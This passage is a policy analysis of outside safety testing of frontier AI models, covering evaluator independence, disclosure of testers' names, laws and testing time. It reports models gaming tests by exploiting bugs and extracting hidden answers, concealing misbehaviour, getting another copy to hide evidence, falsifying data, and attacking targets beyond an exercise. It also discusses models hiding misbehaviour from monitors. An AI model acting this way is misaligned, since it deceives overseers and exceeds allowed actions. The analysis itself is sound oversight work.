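METR had the final checkpoint, so it avoided the problem that had weakened the first outside test of GPT-4, but it ran into a different one.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. It uses software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which METR estimates that a model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself might finish in minutes.

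GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It believes the wording of tasks and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

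The estimate of the time horizon depended on what METR did with the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one set of results can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded on three of the ten, so its 50% horizon is probably below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded on eight, and its horizon is probably well above 40 hours. If the testers exclude the five attempts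 that involved cheating, it succeeded on three of the remaining five, which suggests a horizon somewhat above 40 hours but is based on half as many attempts.

METR lost even more evidence by leaving out the cheating. It had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about such a capable model, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

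None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, since the skill of finding a bug is often not the one the task was designed to measure. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

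#### What METR concluded

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion may well be correct, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own tests.

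METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, which included concealing what it had done, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of how its staff use the model. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

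The weakness in this argument is that open misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch. OpenAI's success in finding it is only modest evidence that the company would catch a model that hid its misbehaviour well. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

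#### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The two sides had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential information and not interfere with METR's judgements about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone.

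However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on information that was still non-public when METR published. METR could probably have published its time-horizon estimates anyway, since it could have repeated those tests on the released model. The company could more easily have blocked METR's view of OpenAI's monitoring, which drew on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. If it had, readers might not have known that anything was missing from the report.

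METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement, arguing that evaluators and developers can learn how to do this work before anyone sets up formal oversight.

### How evaluators can lose their independence

The contract with OpenAI is one of several ways a developer can gain power over an evaluator. An evaluator that has protected itself against one may still be exposed to the others.

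#### Payment

An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. A rule that payment must not depend on the results only partly solves this, because a developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC from the auditor's point of view: if it publishes an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

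*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Faculty is in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic pays for its testing, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. If Faculty's testers are harsh, Accenture could lose this other business as well as the testing contract, though that does not prove the testers will be lenient.

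Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating payers from evaluators through a fund that collects and distributes the money. SecureBio currently asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and states in each public report which applied.

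#### Free access and computing credits

METR takes no fees, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than its testing. It acknowledged in one report that free use of the companies' products and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial".

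Dependence on developers for access is harder to end than dependence on fees. With enough donations, METR could pay for all the tokens it uses on public models, but it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

#### The developer's choice of evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". The companies themselves decide when that is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

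A developer's choice of evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and nobody puts pressure on them. If one of two competent evaluators uses easier tests and the developer always invites that one, each published report will be truthful, but the public will get too favourable an impression of the developer's models.

#### Confidentiality contracts

Outsiders rarely see the terms evaluators agree to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge the projects' independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public. The terms can cover evaluators' notes and records as well as the final report, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over those notes and records could also undermine evaluators' independence.

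Confidentiality rules also affect the developer's staff, who may know what an evaluator should look for. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

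#### Staff who change employers

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now test. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Moves from evaluator to developer may be more troubling, since a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason not to offend it. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who later take jobs at the firms they oversaw.

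Personal ties can matter too. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some staff from AI companies. It also said that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

A complete ban on these ties would exclude many qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. His own experience includes nuclear safety, which suggests that the problem is not unique to AI. It seems more practical to bar people from evaluating a recent or likely future employer than to exclude everyone with industry experience.

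#### Equity

Someone who leaves an AI company may keep shares in it, and often cannot sell them for some time. If that person then tests the company's models, a bad result could reduce their own wealth.

A developer can also own part of an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, it has a financial interest in a company that assesses its main competitor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

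### David Sacks's criticism of METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have permanent access, and Anthropic proposed a central role for METR. This drew attention to METR's ties to people and investors linked to Anthropic. El Destape reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned those ties.

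METR's published policies address part of this criticism, although METR did not write them in reply to Sacks. It takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, and it says it has autonomy over its research methods. METR itself disclosed the shared office and personal relationships, and it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

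These policies deal with direct payments better than with indirect ties. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, along with organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. METR's rule, as El Destape describes it, would not exclude a donor who holds shares in an AI company but doesn't work for it. Sacks's concern about METR's funding and friendships is therefore reasonable, but it is not evidence that METR changed a finding to help Anthropic. To make that case, a critic would need to show that METR judged Anthropic more gently than its competitors on similar evidence.

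### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Several of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network chaired by Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the network announced a standard called AEF-1 at its public launch in San Diego. The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Adoption is voluntary, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

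The standard has two main rules on independence. Section 2.2 bars the developer of the system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers particular kinds, such as staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Under section 2.4, an evaluator can continue its work once it has disclosed a conflict.

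To meet other parts of the AEF-1 standard, SecureBio says it chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and writing of its reports, and states which versions of a model it could use. It has also added some rules of its own. One is meant to guard against developers who prepare their models for the test. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's results on these with its results on questions that others have seen. If the model does much worse on the private questions, its higher score on the others may not reflect real ability.

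#### Does the checklist ask the right questions?

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The checklist's question about staff covers only people who work for the developer while they evaluate it, so it misses those who have just left the company or are about to join. He contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

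Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. One of the evaluators in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The checklist had no question about job talks, but METR appears to have disclosed them anyway, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures. In the other case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist in that report did not mention the earlier job.

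He also objects that section 2.2 bans only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares the competitor held. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about competitors. They let panel members with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

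Bak-Coleman's criticism is strongest on the checklist, because evaluators complete it themselves and are most likely to report what it explicitly asks for. It is weaker against the standard as a whole, because Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose all potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which would surely include a job offer from the company. A question about jobs, consulting and offers within a fixed number of years would close much of this gap in the checklist. Bak-Coleman also raises evaluators' fear of losing access to the developer's next model, which no disclosure rule can remove.

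### The public letter of September 2026

When developers began to promise permanent access for outsiders, evaluators and researchers tried to influence the terms. On 18 September, the forum published an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed by early October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They set out five minimum conditions:

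1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Each company should work with several evaluation organisations that cover different risks, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should be able to redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
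4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue even if they reach such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The conditions are stricter than the terms evaluators had previously accepted. METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol would fail the third, because it gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions about risk. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty would probably fail the first, though that depends on whether Accenture's other work with Anthropic counts as "significant". The letter does not ban all payment by developers, so SecureBio could continue to recover its costs.

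Some of the signatories would benefit from these terms, including staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce and the chief executive of Vals AI, who all signed in a personal capacity. That interest does not make the terms wrong, and people who have negotiated with developers are well placed to know where the contracts fail. But it may help explain why most of the demands concern the companies' conduct rather than the evaluators'. For instance, the signatories want developers to choose evaluators with deep technical expertise, but they do not propose a way to check for it.

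## Should developers have to name their testers?

OpenAI named nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. Google DeepMind also used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro that year, but described them only as civil society and commercial organisations. The comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and grades developers in its AI Safety Index.

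Developers should have to name their testers in most cases, though a few testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A name is of limited use unless the developer also says what the tester examined and found.

### How much developers disclose

A developer that uses outside testers can tell the public more or less about them:

- It can mention outside testers without naming them, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
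- It can name a tester but give no findings. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a Google DeepMind blog post, named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of models including Gemini 3. They did not report what any of the three had found.
- It can name a tester and summarise the findings itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for Apollo Research, SecureBio and several others.
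- It can name a tester and direct readers to the tester's own report. METR published a full report on GPT-5, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's account.

A developer's summary and a tester's own report can leave out different things. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries before release but has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards.

The table shows the most recent model for which each developer's practice is clear.

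| Developer | Model and date of its card or report | How the developer refers to outside testers | Degree of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Apollo Research evaluated a near-final, representative version of Astra" | Named, with OpenAI's summary |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Names UK AISI and Apollo Research, according to the Future of Life Institute | Named, with Anthropic's summary |
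| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | "specialist independent groups" | Unnamed |
| Meta | Llama 4, 2025 | No mention, according to the Future of Life Institute | None |
| xAI | Grok 4, August 2025 | "third-party testing" | Unnamed |

Four of the five rows describe models from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Meta may have changed its practice. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi found that external evaluations were much more explicit in the documents for Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, than in documents from an earlier phase of the industry. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the same month, so the row for Grok 4 may not describe xAI's current practice either.

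xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute show why an unnamed tester is hard to assess. In the July 2025 edition of the index, xAI reported that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. In a later edition, which covered Grok 4, it reported that it had, and that one tester had access for more than five weeks. That is longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI reported for GPT-5. But xAI did not name the testers, so nobody outside could ask them whether this was true. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company also relied on outside testing for its claim that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

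### Google's testers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Fortune (2025) reported that Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer when the magazine asked directly whether UK AISI had been involved. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that for weeks it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing.

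The card Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had the model. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Readers could not tell whether these testers had started work after the first card appeared or Google had left them out of it.

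A later technical report answered some of these questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google paid the testers for their time and let them choose their own methods. Google's staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The account refers to a version called "Preview 05-06", which presumably dates from 6 May, more than a month after the first release, so it is still unclear whether any outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it.

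Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro that November. An article in the newsletter thezvi credited the company with publishing safety results at the same time as the model, but questioned why it had not named the testers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) attributed the tests for chemical and biological risks to "the third party evaluator(s)", so readers could not tell whether Google had used one tester or several.

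About three weeks later, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode in their blog post. They also wrote that Google had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". This suggests that AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the post does not mention that model. Google could presumably have named all four testers in the safety report too, where readers could have matched each one to a result.

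Google disclosed more in 2026. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) named four partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in a trial that let outsiders test a small Gemini model without exposing their questions. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

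Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. It is 217 pages long, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The British AI minister separately identified one of the model's testers, announcing on 12 October that AISI was testing it. Journalists had asked about AISI in connection with Gemini 2.5 Pro and got no answer.

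### What readers can do with a name

Readers who know who tested a model can look for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's list for GPT-5 includes Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. A reader may value the team's work but would not count it as independent. If OpenAI had written only that "nine expert organisations" tested the model, nobody could have made that distinction. Bak-Coleman could point out Anthropic's investment in Goodfire only because OpenAI had named Goodfire as one of its assessors.

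The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it preferred not to disclose its testers' identities. It named one in the later edition of the institute's index, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a Chinese government ministry. Readers could then consider what the academy is good at testing and whose interests it might serve.

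Naming testers also lets others check the developer's account. The article in thezvi argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts Google reported. A tester under a strict contract might refuse to comment, but a journalist would at least know whom to ask. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, AISI publicly reported that it had been unable to verify the final safeguards.

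If a developer names its testers every time, readers can also notice when one disappears from the list. The tester may have had no free staff that month, or the developer might have dropped it for writing an unwelcome report. Outsiders can only investigate if they know the tester was there before. If Google dropped one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's testers from a later release, readers of Google's safety reports could not tell.

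### Reasons to keep a tester anonymous

A tester may worry that its name will look like an endorsement. A company could put a respected institute's name in its system card and let customers assume that the institute had approved the model. Leaving out the name doesn't solve this problem, since "independent experts tested our model" can sound just as reassuring and leaves nobody to correct the impression. It would be better to let the tester approve the sentence that names it, or add its own sentence about what the test could not show.

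Client confidentiality is common in consulting, and a testing firm may not want its customers to know that it also works for their competitors. News that a tester has started work could reveal that a new model is coming, which is a good reason for secrecy before a release but a weak one afterwards. The developer helps to write the contract, so it can ask for permission to name the tester. OpenAI named nine organisations as testers for GPT-5, including two governments and several private groups, which suggests that most testers will agree.

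The risk to staff is more serious. People who test biological or hacking skills may handle models that lack safeguards, which criminals or foreign intelligence services could try to steal. Naming the organisation is usually enough, because readers can judge its competence and conflicts of interest without knowing which employees ran the tests. A consultant who works alone is harder to protect, since the name of the business may identify the person. The developer could then withhold the name but describe the tester's qualifications, payment and ties to the company.

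A government may need to keep part of its work secret. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, and an intelligence agency might not want to reveal that it can test a particular kind of attack. But OpenAI's list for GPT-5 names CAISI and AISI, and Google itself announced that the US government had early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping the questions and results secret therefore doesn't usually require hiding who did the testing. When it does, the developer could write that a government body tested the model and asked to remain anonymous.

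These objections justify exceptions, and a rule could let developers withhold a tester's name as long as they state the reason. If a developer gave "client confidentiality" as the reason for every tester, readers could at least see that its policy was to name none of them.

### What a name does not tell readers

A respected tester's name in a report can mislead readers, because the tester may not have examined the released model. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro names one outside laboratory, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a trial of whether AI models helped novices with biological laboratory work. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. Google explained this clearly, but a reader who looked only for names would have missed it. The unnamed testers did examine Gemini 3 Pro, although in an earlier version that Google judged similar to the final one.

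A list of testers' names also looks equally reassuring whatever the tests found. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported alignment tests by Apollo Research and UK AISI. Apollo had the model perform simulated research on AI welfare. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which looks like a great improvement. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

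Apollo warned that the low rate of misbehaviour it found was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning often contained remarks that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples did. OpenAI deserves credit for including the warning. Without it, Apollo's name and a failure rate of 0.17% would have given readers a much more favourable impression than Apollo intended.

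### Institutes that do not name the models

Government institutes sometimes publish results without naming the models they tested. AISI's jailbreak tests on 22 unnamed models, for example, produced about 3.4 harmful behaviours per 100 attempts. This average could hide large differences between models. One might have failed once in a thousand attempts and another once in ten, and a hospital choosing between them would want to know which was which.

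The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names models in some of its work, including its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 Astra models. But in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI said it had tested more than 30 models and until then had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

An institute has two reasons to be cautious about naming developers. A list of the weakest safeguards would help attackers choose targets, but the institute could wait to publish a name until the developer had fixed the weakness. The institute also depends on voluntary access, and a company that came last in a public ranking might not share its next model. That problem will last as long as access is voluntary, which is a reason to give institutes a legal right to test rather than to keep customers uninformed.

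Governments and researchers can still use anonymous results to see how the whole industry is doing. But these results put little pressure on any particular company, because each company can suggest that the bad results were another company's.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Read literally, this does not require developers to name the evaluators, so a developer could probably comply by writing that outside specialists had tested the model for biological and hacking risks.

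SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report before or when it releases the model, so a delay of several weeks like the one after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release would probably now break the law. The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

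New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to name the evaluators.

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice must disclose more, but mostly to the regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one that has already passed or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Measure 7.4 requires them to explain their choice of evaluator in a report to the AI Office, or justify not using an independent one. They must also include any available reports by evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

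The AI Office should therefore learn who tested a model, but the public might not. The code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the company similar freedom, since it provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". None of the three legal texts clearly requires a developer to name its testers publicly. Legislators in California and New York could change this with a short amendment requiring developers to list the evaluators and what each one tested, instead of "the extent" of their involvement.

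### An example of a minimal entry

Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, could meet such a requirement with one short entry for each tester in its system card. Suppose its independent evaluator was a non-profit called Tarn Evaluations, also invented, which looked for deception:

| Item | Larkfield's entry for L-5 |
|---|---|
| Tester | Tarn Evaluations, a non-profit |
| Subject of the test | Whether L-5 deceives the people who oversee it |
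| Version tested | The checkpoint of 2 March 2026, with and without safeguards. Larkfield released the checkpoint of 27 March, which Tarn did not test. |
| Access window | 9 March to 3 April 2026 |
| Payment and ties | Larkfield paid no fee but provided free use of the model. One Tarn researcher worked at Larkfield until 2025 and took no part in the test. |
| Main finding, in Tarn's words | "L-5 concealed a mistake in 6 of 400 runs. It suspected a test in 150 runs, so the true rate may be higher." |
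| Tarn's own report | Published on 14 April 2026, after Larkfield checked it for confidential information |
| Information withheld | The test questions, at Tarn's request |

Larkfield would know almost all of this before the release, and Tarn would only have to supply the finding and check the rest. If a tester had to stay anonymous, Larkfield would give the reason in the first row and still complete the other rows.

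## How long do testers get, and how can a reader tell?

According to published figures, publicly named outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a frontier model before its release. Two sets of guidance recommend more time. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, calls the same period "often necessary" for substantially new systems. Individual tests are hard to compare with this benchmark, however, because developers and testers count time in different ways.

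### Four ways to count the time

Tarn Evaluations, the invented tester of Larkfield's model L-5, had access from 9 March to 3 April 2026, and Larkfield released the model on 14 April. Suppose that three people at Tarn were busy with another project at first and tested L-5 only from 16 to 27 March. Anyone describing the test could then choose between four figures:

- The gap between first access and release was 36 days.
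- The access window was 26 days, including 20 weekdays.
- Active testing took ten weekdays.
- Staff time was 30 person-days, since three people worked for ten days each.

Larkfield could truthfully announce that Tarn had received L-5 more than five weeks before the release, although Tarn spent only two weeks testing it. None of the four figures shows that Tarn tested an older checkpoint than the one Larkfield released, so readers have to check separately which checkpoint was tested.

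Staff time is the best measure of how much work went into a test, but developers and testers rarely publish it. OpenAI came close when it reported that more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team had tested GPT-5 over several weeks. METR, which had fewer than 50 full-time staff even a year later, could not have done as much work in the same period.

### What developers and testers have disclosed

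*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, compiles the testing durations published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections but advised readers to consult the original sources. The entries for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agree with Anthropic's system card and METR's report.

The list appears to misattribute a statement that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. It credits "Stein et al.", but the same words appear in a footnote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Elsewhere, that paper gives the period as one week.

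The table combines this list with later information. "Not given" means the tester's report leaves out the duration, and "not confirmed" means it is uncertain whether anyone published the duration.

| Model and date | Tester | Published figure | What the figure measures | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access window | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | One week | Most of the testing | Not confirmed |
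| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Testing, in two accounts | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | Over three weeks, up to five | Longest access window | "Preview 05-06" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Testing | Early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed | Over five weeks | Longest access window | Released version, according to xAI |
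| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Gap before release | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Testing | Early and final checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing | Not confirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Access window and part of the testing | Not confirmed |
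| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Access window | Not confirmed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Gap before release | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | – | Final checkpoint |
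| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing | Near-final version |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not confirmed | – | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | UK AISI | Not confirmed | – | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | UK AISI | Not confirmed | – | Not confirmed |

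The durations for GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 and CAISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 are as miclchen quoted them from the developers' or testers' documents. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the two longest in the table, come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute. The testers in both cases are unnamed.

The list is also biased because miclchen left out models with no published test duration. If developers disclose long tests more readily than short ones, typical windows are shorter than the table suggests.

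Even two accounts of the same test can seem to disagree. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". Both figures are right if OpenAI was counting working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays.

The date of a tester's report is also a poor guide to how long the tester had. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation 7 August. Those two dates don't show how much of the work METR did before the launch.

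METR's testing time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview in September 2024 to a week for GPT-4.5 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (2026) gave no access dates or number of testing days for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether METR got more or less time with that model.

### Did METR have 20 business days with GPT-5?

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were 20 weekdays from 10 July through 6 August, which matches the benchmark.

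But both the Code and AEF-1 are about the time an evaluation needs, so the testing period is the fairer comparison. METR said its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days, which is a week short.

It is also unclear whether METR kept its access until the release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before the release was more than two weeks and at most three. If OpenAI counted METR's access in the ordinary way, that access ended or was interrupted before release day.

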